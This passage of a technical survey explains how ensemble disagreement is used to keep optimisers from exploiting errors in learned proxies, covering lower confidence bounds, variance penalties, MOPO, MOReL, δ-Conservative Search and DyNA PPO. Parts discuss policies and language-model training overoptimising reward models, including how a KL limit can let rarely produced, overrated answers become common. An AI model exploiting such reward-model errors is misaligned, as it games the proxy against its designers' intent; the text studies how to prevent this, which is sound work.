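| Predictions | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 3.6, 3.4, 3.5, 1.0, 3.5 | 2.6, 2.4, 2.5, 2.3, 2.7 |
| μ | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| σ | 0.063 | 1.002 | 0.141 |
| μ − σ | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2.36 |
| μ − 0.5σ² | 1.998 | 2.498 | 2.490 |
| μ − σ² | 1.996 | 1.996 | 2.480 |
| Lowest member | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

B has the highest mean, although one network predicts only 1.0 for it. C ranks first by the lower confidence bound with β = 1 and by the lowest prediction from any member. With the variance penalty, B ranks first by 0.008 at λ = 0.5, and C ranks first at λ = 1. The predictions alone aren't enough to tell which choice is right. If the prediction of 1.0 is wrong, B is the best sequence by about one unit.

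The lower confidence bound ranks B first when β is below 0.58, C first when β is between 0.58 and 6.4, and A first when β is above 6.4. A very large β therefore selects the candidate for which the networks' predictions differ least, even if that candidate is mediocre.

β is a pure number because σ has the same units as the score. λ has units of one over the score, so its effect depends on the scale of measurement. If the laboratory expressed the same activities in units a tenth as large, every prediction would be ten times higher. The lower confidence bound would rank the sequences as before. The variance penalty at λ = 0.5 would now give B a score of 30 − 50.2 = −20.2 and C a score of 25 − 1 = 24, so the choice would switch from B to C. To keep the old ranking, the laboratory would have to divide λ by ten.

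A variance penalty acts like a lower confidence bound whose β grows with the disagreement, since β = λσ. At λ = 0.5, the effective β is 0.5 for B and 0.07 for C, so small disagreements barely lower the score while large ones lower it heavily.

There is a reason to penalise variance in particular. Suppose the candidates' true values are normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and the proxy's error at x is normal with standard deviation σ. The best estimate of the true value is then

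μ − [σ²/(s² + σ²)](μ − m).

When σ is small compared with s, the correction for the winner's curse is close to a variance penalty with λ = (μ − m)/s². For large σ, the exact correction levels off at μ − m, while the penalty keeps growing. A mean that already includes this correction, as an exact Bayesian posterior mean does, needs no penalty if the goal is a high average outcome. The mean of an ensemble of ordinary networks is not guaranteed to include it.

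### What taking the lowest score does

If the five predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the distribution's mean. This is the constant κₙ from the winner's curse, with n = 5 and the sign reversed, so on average the rule acts like a lower confidence bound with β = 1.16. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) and *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) both interpret the rule this way for ensembles that predict a robot's future reward. The equivalent β is 0.85 with three members and 1.54 with ten, so adding members makes the search more pessimistic even if nothing else changes.

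The result for a particular candidate depends on whether the odd prediction is high or low. The lowest of five numbers can be anywhere from 0.5 to 2 of their own standard deviations below their mean. B is close to the upper extreme because its one odd prediction is low. The mirror image of B, with predictions of 2.4, 2.6, 2.5, 5.0 and 2.5, has the same μ and σ, but its lowest score is 2.4, so it ranks above C under the lowest-member rule. Its one very high score is the kind of error a search is likely to exploit. The lowest-member rule ignores that score, whereas the lower confidence bound still gives the candidate 2.00.

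In a related argument for the lowest-member rule, Coste and colleagues point out that it does not overrate an answer as long as at least one member does not. If the score is the mean instead, one of five members overrating an answer by 10 units raises the mean by 2 units, and a search can exploit that. The lowest-member rule has no weight to tune, but Coste and colleagues note that its pessimism can reduce performance.

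### What the lower confidence bound guarantees

Suppose that, at every candidate x, the gap between μ(x) and the true value f(x) is at most βσ(x). Let x̂ be the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound and x* the one with the highest true value. Then

f(x̂) ≥ μ(x̂) − βσ(x̂) ≥ μ(x*) − βσ(x*) ≥ f(x*) − 2βσ(x*).

The first step holds because the proxy overrates x̂ by at most βσ(x̂). The second holds because x̂ has the highest bound. The third holds because the proxy underrates x* by at most βσ(x*). The chosen candidate therefore falls short of the best one by at most 2βσ(x*).

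The bound doesn't depend on disagreement about any other candidate, so a million badly understood sequences do no harm if the data cover the best one well. For a search that maximises μ alone, the same steps only limit the shortfall to βσ(x̂) + βσ(x*), and σ(x̂) may be very large because such a search tends to end on unfamiliar inputs. The argument for the penalised search also works with any other candidate in place of x*. If the laboratory already has a good sequence on which the networks nearly agree, the sequence chosen by the penalised search can't be much worse than it.

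The rule maximises the value a designer can count on, not the chance of finding the best candidate, so the guarantee doesn't always make pessimism the better choice. In the example with β = 1, the premise implies that C's true value is between 2.36 and 2.64, and B's is between 2.00 and 4.00. Choosing C guarantees at least 2.36, compared with 2.00 for B. But it could give up as much as 1.64 relative to B, while choosing B could give up at most 0.64 relative to C.

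*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves the same result for sequences of decisions based on a fixed dataset. The shortfall is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path the best policy would take. For linear models, the paper also derives a penalty that satisfies the premise with high probability. In the simplest case, where every option has its own feature, the penalty is β/√(N + 1) for an option that appears N times in the data. The paper shows that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

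There is no comparable proof for disagreement between deep networks. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates the bound and identifies the remaining problem as finding a penalty that is valid but small.

### Why calibration does not supply the premise

The premise has to hold for every candidate at once, which is a much stronger requirement than calibration. Suppose the errors are independent and normal, each with standard deviation exactly σ(x). With β = 2, the premise holds for any one candidate with probability 95%, but the probability that it holds for all of 1,000 candidates is about 10⁻²⁰. Raising that probability to 95% takes β = 4.05 for 1,000 candidates and 5.45 for a million.

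Jin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between slot machines. Each machine's estimated payout is the average of its past payouts, so the estimates are right on average but noisiest for machines with few past plays. Suppose one machine pays 1 unit on average and has 100 past plays, while twenty others pay 0 on average and have one past play each. If single payouts have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate belongs to one of the machines that pay 0 about 96% of the time. Subtracting two standard errors from each estimate reduces this to about 5%. The penalty can therefore help a lot even when β is too small for the guarantee to hold.

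That calculation requires the right σ for every machine, which average calibration does not provide. Suppose 950 of 1,000 sequences have errors below 2σ, and the proxy overrates the other 50 by 10σ. Coverage at 2σ is 95%, close to the ideal. With β = 2, the lower confidence bound still overrates those 50 sequences by 8σ, and they are the ones a search is most likely to return.

### MOPO and penalised rewards

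In model-based reinforcement learning, the designer can subtract the penalty at every step of a simulated run. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a policy in a learned simulator on the reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where s is the state, a is the action and u estimates the error in the predicted next state. A policy may still take a risky action if the later rewards are large enough to make up for the penalty.

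Their theorem assumes that u is never smaller than the true error, measured as a distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next state. The trained policy's true total reward is then at least that of any other policy minus 2λ times the sum of u along the other policy's simulated path, with rewards and u both discounted by a factor γ per step. The policy that generated the recordings stays close to the data, so u should be small along its path, and the trained policy should do at least nearly as well as that policy.

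In the theory, λ converts an error in the next state into lost future reward. If rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, one suitable value is γr_max/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1. The value is this large because one wrong transition could affect every later reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ because their error estimate, u, is only a heuristic. They advise a larger λ if u understates the error and a smaller one if u overstates it.

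In MOPO, u is the largest noise estimate that any ensemble member outputs. Later descriptions of MOPO can mislead on this point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically ensemble disagreement, and *MOBODY* (2025) does use the standard deviation across seven models. Yu and colleagues compared the noise estimate with a disagreement penalty, defined as the largest distance between one member's prediction and the ensemble mean, and with a penalty equal to the simulator's true error where they could calculate it. The table gives average total rewards over six runs.

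| Penalty | HalfCheetah, same task as the recordings | Walker2d, same task | HalfCheetah, new task: jumping | Ant, new task: running at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest noise estimate | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| True error | 6,984 | not available | 3,819 | not available |

The penalty made the most difference on the new tasks, where a good policy has to go beyond the recorded data. On HalfCheetah's original task, removing it left average rewards almost the same but made them vary more from run to run. Penalizing disagreement worked about as well as penalizing the noise estimates on the original tasks and somewhat worse on the new ones. Even the true error was not the best penalty on the jumping task, perhaps because an error in the next state does not always change the total reward much.

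### When to seek disagreement instead

A designer who can query the true objective again may have reason to add βσ instead of subtracting it, and so maximise the upper confidence bound, μ + βσ. Jin and colleagues describe their penalty as the usual exploration bonus with its sign flipped. In the example, the upper confidence bound with β = 1 is 2.06 for A, 4.00 for B and 2.64 for C, so the laboratory would test B. If B is good, the laboratory has found a better sequence, and if not, it has lost one experiment but learned which networks were wrong.

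Whether σ should lower or raise a sequence's score depends on whether the laboratory tests the sequence before using it. Suppose the laboratory already knows that C's activity is 2.5, and believes that B's is 3.5 with probability 0.8 and 1.0 with probability 0.2. Testing B and keeping the better sequence gives an expected activity of 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 3.3. Using B untested gives an expected activity of 3.0, with a one-in-five chance of ending up with 1.0. Testing limits the loss from an overestimate to the cost of the test, so a high σ becomes a reason to choose a sequence. This applies even in the last round of experiments, provided the laboratory uses only sequences it has measured.

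*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (Riaz, Umer and colleagues, May 2026) describes UG-TTT, a method that seeks disagreement. UG-TTT trains a language model while the model writes programs to solve mathematical problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square. A program checker scores every attempt exactly. Only the best attempt matters, so a bad one wastes little more than computing time.

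UG-TTT keeps five LoRA adapters on one frozen language model. At each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes the entropy of the adapters' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. With two adapters, this difference is zero if both give the same two tokens equal probability, because their predictions match, and one bit if each gives all its probability to a different token. The method averages the difference over the 7% of tokens where it is highest, standardises the result within each group of eight attempts and adds it as a bonus to the training signal. Training on the same attempts tends to make the adapters alike, so the loss includes a term that keeps them different.

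The best reward rose by 0.2% to 0.4% on three of the four problems and fell by 0.03% on the fourth. These gains are small, and each comes from a single random seed. When the researchers removed the term that keeps the adapters different, disagreement fell to almost zero and the gain on the circle problem disappeared. This test removed both the diversity and the bonus, so it can't show how much the bonus contributed.

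The adapters also disagree about what to write next rather than how good an attempt is, so their disagreement does not estimate a proxy's error. The bonus is safe because the checker is exact. A learned reward model would probably be least reliable on the unusual programs that the bonus favours, so the bonus would push the search towards the model's errors. Riaz and colleagues warn that the bonus would need recalibrating for a learned or noisy checker.

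### Choosing β with a few true evaluations

Studies disagree on how much the penalty's weight matters. Coste and colleagues found λ = 0.5 best for best-of-n, though most reasonable values worked well. Lu and colleagues tuned MOPO-style penalties separately for twelve sets of robot recordings, and the best weights ranged from 0.21 to 39. Some of that range comes from uncertainty measures having different units, but the weights still ranged from 0.99 to 37 where the ensemble standard deviation was the best measure. Whether it was better to penalize the variance or the standard deviation also depended on the robot. Variance never performed well for Hopper, but it brought large gains over the standard deviation for HalfCheetah.

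Lu and colleagues also tried adjusting the weight automatically during training to meet one fixed target on every dataset. The average score was 49.0, compared with 34.2 for their implementation of MOPO and 65.2 with separate tuning for each dataset. Both improved versions also changed other settings, including the length of simulated runs, so the weight accounts for only part of the gain.

A laboratory that can measure about fifty sequences can choose β directly:

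1. Run the same search with β = 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.
2. Take the ten highest-scoring sequences from each run and measure them, counting any duplicates once.
3. Compare the average measured value for each β.
4. If several averages are too close to separate, choose the largest β among them.
5. Measure some new sequences from the chosen search to estimate how good its results are.

Ten sequences per setting give only a rough comparison. If their measured values have a standard deviation of 1 unit, each average has a standard error of 0.32, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.45, so a gap below about 0.9 units could be chance. The fifth step is necessary because the best of five averages tends to be too high (the winner's curse). If all five settings were equally good, the highest average would be too high by about 0.37 units.

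If the laboratory can make fewer measurements, it can limit them to the sequences on which the choice of β depends. In the A, B, C example, two measurements can show whether B or C is better, and so whether a β above or below 0.58 would have made the right choice. One such comparison is weak evidence about the best β for other sequences, but comparing several different pairs would start to show whether high disagreement usually indicates an overestimate.

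When a bad result could cause damage, as with a physical robot, it is safer to start with a large β and reduce it in steps, stopping when the true results get worse. A multiplier from conformal prediction is a reasonable starting value, but it is chosen to control how often the lower bound fails, so the β that gives the highest true value may be larger or smaller. β also needs rechecking if the search becomes stronger, because a value that was large enough for a weaker search may be too small.

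## Letting disagreement set how far a search moves and when it stops

A penalty on disagreement changes which candidate ranks first, but it doesn't limit where the search can go. A DNA sequence far from all the measured ones can still rank first if its predicted activity outweighs the penalty, which happens easily when σ is too small for that sequence. Disagreement can also restrict the search itself, by setting how many letters of a known sequence the search may change or when it should stop relying on the proxy.

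### δ-Conservative Search step by step

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design*, propose a method called δ-Conservative Search for laboratories that can measure a new batch of sequences every round. The parameter δ is a probability that sets how much of a known sequence the search may rewrite. Each round has six steps:

1. Train the proxy on all the sequences measured so far.
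2. Draw a known sequence x, favouring those with high measured values.
3. Mask each letter of x independently with probability δ.
4. Fill the masked positions from left to right with letters chosen by a generative policy, and keep the other letters.
5. Score the new sequence with the proxy, and train the policy on a mixture of new and known sequences. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times.
6. Use steps 2 to 4 to produce a batch of proposals, measure them and add them to the data.

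In step 2, the chance of picking a sequence as the starting point is proportional to 1/(0.01N + rank), where N is the number of measured sequences. With 10,000 sequences, the best is about 11 times as likely to be picked as the thousandth, and about half of all draws come from the top tenth.

The policy is a GFlowNet, or generative flow network. It builds a sequence one letter at a time and learns to produce each complete sequence with probability proportional to its reward, so a sequence with a reward of 3 should appear three times as often as one with a reward of 1. This gives more variety than gradient ascent, which suits a laboratory that measures many sequences at once. Training minimises

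[log(Z · P(x) / R(x))]²,

where P(x) is the policy's probability of producing x, R(x) is the reward and Z is a constant that training also adjusts. The loss is zero when P(x) = R(x)/Z. It applies to any sequence, whether or not the policy would have produced it, so the designer is free to choose the training sequences. δ-Conservative Search chooses sequences close to measured ones, which keeps most of the proxy's scores for distant sequences out of the policy's training.

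The search masks an average of δL letters in a known sequence of length L, and the policy fills them in. At δ = 0 the search only repeats known sequences, and at δ = 1 it masks every letter and writes each sequence from scratch. The value of δL only roughly sets how far the search moves from a known sequence, because the number of masks varies by chance and the policy sometimes puts the original letter back.

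Even a small radius contains many candidates. In the 200-letter liver example, more than five billion sequences differ from any given sequence at exactly four positions. The winner's curse therefore still applies inside the radius, though the proxy is more likely to score sequences there correctly.

### How much disagreement changes the radius

The designer can keep δ constant or reduce it for starting sequences on which the proxy is uncertain:

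δ(x) = δ_const − λσ(x).

The result is clipped to between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues compute σ(x) from MC dropout or from an ensemble of three networks. They choose δ_const so that the search masks roughly 4 to 15 letters, and λ so that λσ is about 1/L at the average σ. Subtracting 1/L from δ means that the search masks one fewer letter on average in a sequence of any length L.

In their tests on RNA sequences of 14 letters, δ_const was 0.5 and λ was 5. The average σ in the first round was between 0.005 and 0.012. The table adds other values of σ for comparison.

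| σ at the starting sequence | δ | Average number of masks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.005 | 0.475 | 6.65 |
| 0.012 | 0.44 | 6.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 or more | 0 | 0 |

Average disagreement removes less than one mask out of seven. Chance has a larger effect, since the number of masks at δ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 1.9. σ would have to be at least four times its average to halve the radius. Three networks also give only a rough estimate of σ, so some of the variation in δ between sequences is sampling error.

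The formula uses σ at the known starting sequence because δ must be set before the search can generate a new one. But the proxy was trained on the starting sequence, so the networks' predictions may agree there and still differ widely for sequences a few letters away. For example, a search that starts from a measured sequence with two binding sites uses the same δ whether the new letters leave those sites alone or create several more. At best, σ at the starting point indicates how well the data cover the surrounding region. A laboratory could also compute σ for each finished proposal and discard those above some limit.

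Kim and colleagues reward disagreement in the finished proposals. They train the policy to maximize an upper confidence bound, f̂(x) + κσ(x), with κ = 1 in the RNA and protein tests. High disagreement therefore shortens the move when it occurs at the starting sequence, but raises the reward when it occurs at the proposed one. This suits a laboratory that measures every proposal before using it, but a laboratory that must use its design untested should drop the κσ(x) term.

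### Results of restricting the search

The TF-Bind-8 task shows most clearly why distance matters. The goal is to find an eight-letter DNA sequence that binds strongly to a particular protein, and the true scores of all 65,536 possible sequences are available. Kim and colleagues made a version called Hard TF-Bind-8, in which they gave the proxy only 1,024 sequences, all close to one reference sequence and scoring below that sequence's score of 0.431. They also set every true score below 0.3 to zero, to imitate protein design, where many variants do not work at all.

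The proxy predicted the 1,024 known sequences accurately but was unreliable on the rest. The correlation between predicted and true scores fell as more distant sequences were included. A search with δ = 0.25, which masks two letters on average, did better than an unrestricted one. This result supports limiting the search distance, but Kim and colleagues did not plot the proxy's error against σ, so the result does not show that σ identifies the sequences the proxy gets wrong.

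In the main experiments, each search ran for ten rounds and measured 128 sequences per round. The natural comparison is GFN-AL, the method from *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (2022), which uses the same kind of policy but generates every proposal from scratch. *AdaLead* (2020) describes an evolutionary search that mutates and recombines the best sequences. The table gives the median true score of the best 128 sequences after the last round, averaged over five runs.

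| Task | Length | Average masks before adjusting for σ | GFN-AL | AdaLead | δ-Conservative Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA-A | 14 | 7 | 0.838 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| RNA-B | 14 | 7 | 0.858 | 0.817 | 0.929 |
| RNA-C | 14 | 7 | 0.774 | 0.723 | 0.972 |
| TF-Bind-8 | 8 | 4 | 0.947 | 0.937 | 0.971 |
| AAV (shell protein of a gene-therapy virus) | 90 | 4.5 | 0.509 | 0.505 | 0.663 |
| GFP (green fluorescent protein) | 238 | 11.9 | 3.511 | 3.549 | 3.567 |

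The best of the 15,307 initial AAV sequences scored 0.500. GFN-AL raised the best score to 0.560, and δ-Conservative Search raised it to 0.708. Kim and colleagues repeated this test with initial data from only the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of sequences, which makes the proxy less reliable for good sequences. All the searches did worse with poorer data, but δ-Conservative Search still scored highest.

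The restricted search also ended up further from the initial AAV dataset, with an average distance (novelty) of 10.2 for its best 128 sequences, compared with 2.0 for GFN-AL. The limit applies to each move from a measured sequence, and every round adds new measured sequences to start from. The search can therefore get far from the initial data in ten rounds, while the proxy only has to be right over one short move at a time. GFN-AL's low figure probably means that few of its proposals scored well enough to replace initial sequences in the best 128. If a laboratory could make no new measurements, the starting points would never change, and δ would also limit the total distance.

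The gains on standard TF-Bind-8 and GFP are smaller. The initial TF-Bind-8 data contain half of all possible sequences, so little of the search space is unfamiliar. On GFP, where the score is brightness on a logarithmic scale, the best score rose from 3.572 in the initial data to 3.592, compared with 3.578 for GFN-AL. The "true" GFP scores came from another trained network, whose errors a search can also exploit, so these results are weaker evidence than laboratory measurements would be.

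### The gain from a small radius and the gain from adapting it

The effect of the radius is clearest on a harder GFP benchmark, where the initial sequences score poorly and lie far from the best known ones. Kim and colleagues ran 15 rounds of 256 measurements each and reported the median normalised score of the best 128 sequences.

| Search | Average masks | GFP Medium | GFP Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
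| δ = 1 (GFN-AL) | 238 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| δ = 0.05 | 11.9 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| δ = 0.01 | 2.4 | 1.06 | 0.86 |
| AdaLead | – | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| LatProtRL | – | 0.93 | 0.85 |

On GFP Hard, reducing δ from 1 to 0.01 raised the score from 0.09 to 0.86. Kim and colleagues label these runs only by δ and do not say whether σ adjusted it. Under their rule for choosing λ, the adjustment would remove about one mask, while lowering δ from 1 to 0.01 removes 236. Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from the choice of δ.

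The AdaLead and LatProtRL results suggest the same conclusion. AdaLead does not use disagreement to set the size of its moves, and in Kim and colleagues' other tests it changed about one letter per mutation step. It still beat the δ = 0.05 search on both benchmarks. LatProtRL, a reinforcement-learning method for protein design, came within 0.01 of the best result on GFP Hard. Kim and colleagues took both sets of figures from an earlier paper.

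Part of the gain also comes from where the search starts. A search that masks 2.4 letters of a good GFP sequence keeps the other 236, whereas a search at δ = 1 discards the whole sequence. The comparison between δ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 is less affected by the starting point because both searches keep most of the sequence, and δ = 0.01 still gained 0.26 on GFP Hard.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of adapting δ by running the search with δ_const alone and then with the σ term included. Adapting δ gave higher scores throughout on RNA-A and mostly higher scores on Hard TF-Bind-8. Even without the σ term, the search beat all the other methods on RNA-A.

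This comparison is confounded because the adaptive search also has a smaller radius on average. Since σ is never negative, the adaptive δ never exceeds δ_const. On RNA-A, the adaptive search masked about 6.2 to 6.6 letters in the first round instead of 7. On Hard TF-Bind-8, where a more cautious search did well anyway, a slightly smaller constant δ might have produced the same gain. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of a smaller radius overall from the benefit of shrinking it more where the networks disagree.

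A laboratory could separate them with two controls. One fixes δ at the average of the adaptive values, for example 0.46 on the RNA task. The other shuffles σ among the starting sequences, which preserves the distribution of radii but removes its connection to disagreement. If the real σ does no better than the shuffled one, the laboratory can skip computing it. It makes sense to tune δ_const first, since it has a much larger effect. Reducing it from Kim and colleagues' default of 0.05 to 0.01 on GFP and to 0.025 on AAV improved the results further.

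### DyNA PPO's checks on its proxies

Disagreement can also determine when a search ends. *Model-based reinforcement learning for biological sequence design* (Dohan, Colwell and colleagues, 2020) proposes DyNA PPO for laboratories with few rounds of measurement. The method trains a policy to write sequences using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Between laboratory rounds, the policy trains against proxies fitted to the earlier measurements, and it could overoptimise badly because there are no new true scores to correct it.

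Before the search begins, DyNA PPO fits several models and tests each by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other four. According to *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets*, the recommended rule is to admit a model to the ensemble only if its R², the share of the variance in measured values that it explains, is at least 0.5. This threshold is lenient, since a model that barely passes has a typical error of about 71% of the standard deviation of the measurements. But it removes models that have learned almost nothing, which would otherwise add disagreement unrelated to how familiar a sequence is.

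Cross-validation uses sequences like the ones the models trained on, so it cannot detect when a search has moved away from them. The version of DyNA PPO in *AdaLead* adds a stopping rule for this case. The policy trains against the ensemble for up to 20 virtual rounds, but the search ends early if the standard deviation of the models' predictions exceeds twice its value in the first virtual round.

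Because the limit is a ratio, multiplying every σ by the same factor does not change when the search stops. The rule therefore works without the rescaling methods described earlier, but it has several weaknesses:

- If the first virtual round already contains unfamiliar sequences, the initial σ is high and the limit is correspondingly loose.
- If σ is an average over a batch, a few very uncertain sequences can go unnoticed among many familiar ones.
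- If σ grows in proportion to the prediction, as Verdoja and Kyrki found for dropout, a search that doubles the predicted score will stop whether or not the proxy is wrong.

The true score may not peak when σ doubles. A laboratory could choose a better ratio by saving sequences when σ reaches 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 times its initial value and measuring ten from each point. As with β, the ratio would apply only to searches of similar strength.

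In Kim and colleagues' experiments, DyNA PPO never improved on the best initial sequence for AAV or GFP, and its median score on RNA-A was 0.507, compared with 0.838 for GFN-AL. These poor results are weak evidence about the stopping rule, which can limit the damage from a bad search but does not lead the search to better sequences. The policy also generated every sequence from scratch, and Kim and colleagues replaced the recommended mixture of models with an ensemble of convolutional networks.

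### MOReL's halt inside the simulator

A stopping rule can also be part of the problem that the policy learns to solve. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, did this for model-based reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recordings. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MOReL the canonical method for penalising a learned simulator outside its data. It works as follows:

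1. Train a deep ensemble of four networks to predict a robot's next state.
2. For any state s and action a, compute the largest distance between two networks' predictions, disc(s, a).
3. Treat the pair as unknown if this distance exceeds a threshold.
4. When a simulated run reaches an unknown pair, send it to an extra state called HALT, where it stays and receives a reward of −κ at every later step.
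5. Train a policy in this modified simulator.

The threshold is the average of disc over the recorded data plus β times its standard deviation. If the average is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.1 and β is 3, the simulator treats any pair with disc above 0.5 as unknown.

Halting carries a large penalty. If future rewards lose 1% of their value per step (γ = 0.99) and κ = 1, entering HALT gives the policy a return of −κγ/(1 − γ) = −99. Suppose a safe route returns 50 and a risky one returns 60 unless it halts. The risky route is better only if its chance of halting is below about 6%. Under MOPO's penalty, by contrast, the run continues, and later rewards can make up for one uncertain step. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also points out this difference.

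A hard threshold has the advantage that no predicted reward, however large, can lead the policy into states where disagreement exceeds it. The disadvantage is that the penalty in the example jumps from zero at disc = 0.49 to 99 units at disc = 0.51. The policy may therefore end up just below the threshold, in states where the networks agree more than they should.

The threshold must also account for the length of a run. If disc were normally distributed over the data and independent between steps, a threshold at three standard deviations would flag 0.13% of ordinary steps, and about three in four runs of 1,000 such steps would halt. Real disagreements are not independent between neighbouring steps, but a threshold that looks lenient for one step can still be strict for a whole run. The right threshold also depends on the number of networks. For normally distributed predictions of a single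 quantity, the largest gap between two members averages 2.1 standard deviations with four networks and 3.1 with ten, so the designer must recompute the threshold after changing the size of the ensemble.

### What the halt guarantees and how it performed

Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the modified simulator is close to a lower bound on its true value. Let J(π) be the true total reward of policy π and J_p(π) its total reward in the modified simulator. If rewards lie between −R and R, κ = R, and simulated runs begin in the right starting states, then

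J_p(π) ≤ J(π) + 2γRα/(1 − γ)²,

where α is the largest error in the predicted distribution of the next state among pairs that the method treats as known. The error is a total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the last term is 19,800α. To keep it below 10 units, when total rewards can range from −100 to 100, α must be below about 0.0005. The theorem gives a reason for the design, but in practice it is unlikely to give a useful number.

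They also bound how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. Apart from terms for simulator error and imperfect training, the shortfall is at most

[2R/(1 − γ)] · E[γᵀ],

where T is the number of steps before the best policy first reaches an unknown pair. With the same γ and R, this is about 1.3 units if T = 500 and 121 units if T = 50. The method can therefore come close to the best policy when that policy stays near the data for a long time. When it leaves early, no method that relies only on the recordings can do much better in the worst case, as Kidambi and colleagues also prove.

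The theorem assumes that the predictions for known pairs are accurate, and agreement between four networks does not guarantee that. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* analyses a variant, closer to the practical method, that measures the largest disagreement between any two models consistent with the data. If the true dynamics are among those models, small disagreement implies small error, because every model must then be close to the true one. But four trained networks are only a small sample of the models that fit the data, so the truth can lie outside their range.

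MOReL did well in experiments with simulated robots despite this gap between theory and practice. Kidambi and colleagues compared it with a policy from the same kind of model-based training without the halt. That policy at first matched several earlier methods, but its true reward could fall quickly after a few hundred training steps on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, following the overoptimisation curve. With the halt, the true reward rose almost steadily. The reward in the modified simulator never greatly exceeded the true reward, so a designer could have used it to monitor progress without running the robot.

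They also compared MOReL with other methods on the standard D4RL recordings. The table shows normalised scores averaged over four datasets per robot. CQL, one of those methods, learns cautious estimates of future reward without a simulator.

| Robot | MOReL | MOPO | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 40.3 | 48.3 | 47.1 |
| Hopper | 87.8 | 32.7 | 64.3 |
| Walker2d | 65.1 | 28.8 | 53.2 |
| All twelve datasets | 64.4 | 36.6 | 54.9 |

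MOReL beat MOPO on all eight Hopper and Walker2d datasets and lost on all four HalfCheetah datasets. One reason may be that Hopper and Walker2d fall over easily, so a single badly predicted step can ruin a run and a rule that forbids such steps outright works well. But the two methods also differ in how they measure uncertainty and train their policies, so the scores do not isolate the effect of halting.

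A halt keeps the policy near the data, so the quality of the data limits the result. When Kidambi and colleagues replaced recordings from a partly trained policy with the same amount of data from a random one, the true reward fell from 3,642 to 2,354 on Hopper and from 6,028 to 2,698 on HalfCheetah. δ-Conservative Search can get past this limit because each round of measurements provides new starting points, whereas MOReL cannot until someone records more data.

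MOReL and the doubling rule in DyNA PPO also differ in how strongly they push the search towards low disagreement. MOReL's training, like any penalty on σ, favours states where disagreement is misleadingly low. DyNA PPO's policy gains nothing by keeping σ low, because the rule uses σ only to decide when to end the search. This should make σ more reliable in DyNA PPO, though no experiment here compares the two directly. However, the rule does not guide the search away from uncertain sequences before stopping it.

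### Limits that ignore disagreement

A fixed trust region limits the search to a set distance from a starting point. The constant version of δ-Conservative Search is a soft trust region around each measured sequence. CbAS, a method for sequence design, instead keeps a generative model close to its original version by giving less weight to generated sequences that the original model would rarely produce. TuRBO enlarges its trust region after measured improvements and shrinks it after repeated failures.

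In Kim and colleagues' experiments, neither CbAS nor TuRBO improved on the best initial AAV sequence, and their median scores on RNA-A were 0.467 and 0.670, respectively. Limiting how far a search moves is therefore not enough. The search also needs good starting points and a policy that can find improvements near them.

A distance limit works even when σ is unreliable. In the protein benchmark by Greenman and colleagues, σ was nearly unrelated to error on the most distant sequences. A search that relied on σ there could move far away while σ stayed low, but a limit of five changed letters would still hold. The disadvantage of a distance limit is that it counts all changes equally, although one changed letter in a binding site can matter more than five elsewhere. Disagreement could in principle distinguish these two moves, if the networks were trained on enough examples of each.

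PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each update, but it measures the change from the previous policy, so many small updates can add up to a large move away from the data. δ-Conservative Search starts each move from a sequence with a measured value, so the moves add up only after the laboratory has tested the intermediate sequences.

For language models, the usual limit is a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning then maximises the average reward minus η times the KL divergence from the original model, where η sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy has the form

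π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/η),

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of answer y and R(y) is its reward. Suppose η = 1 and two answers to the same prompt both have a reward of 3. The penalty lets both grow by the same factor, e³ or about 20 before normalisation, even if the reward models disagree by σ = 0.1 on one and σ = 3 on the other. If the designer replaces R with a lower confidence bound with β = 1, the factors become about 18 and 1. The KL penalty limits how far the model moves overall, and the disagreement penalty affects which answers it moves towards, so a designer can use both.

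KL divergence is also an average, so a limit on it can still allow rare failures to become much more common. Suppose a kind of answer has a probability of one in a million under the original model, and training raises it to one in a hundred while leaving the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, compared with 1.4 nats for choosing the best of ten answers. If the reward model badly overrates that kind of answer, one response in a hundred will be bad despite the small divergence.

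## Effects on the true score in design and language-model experiments

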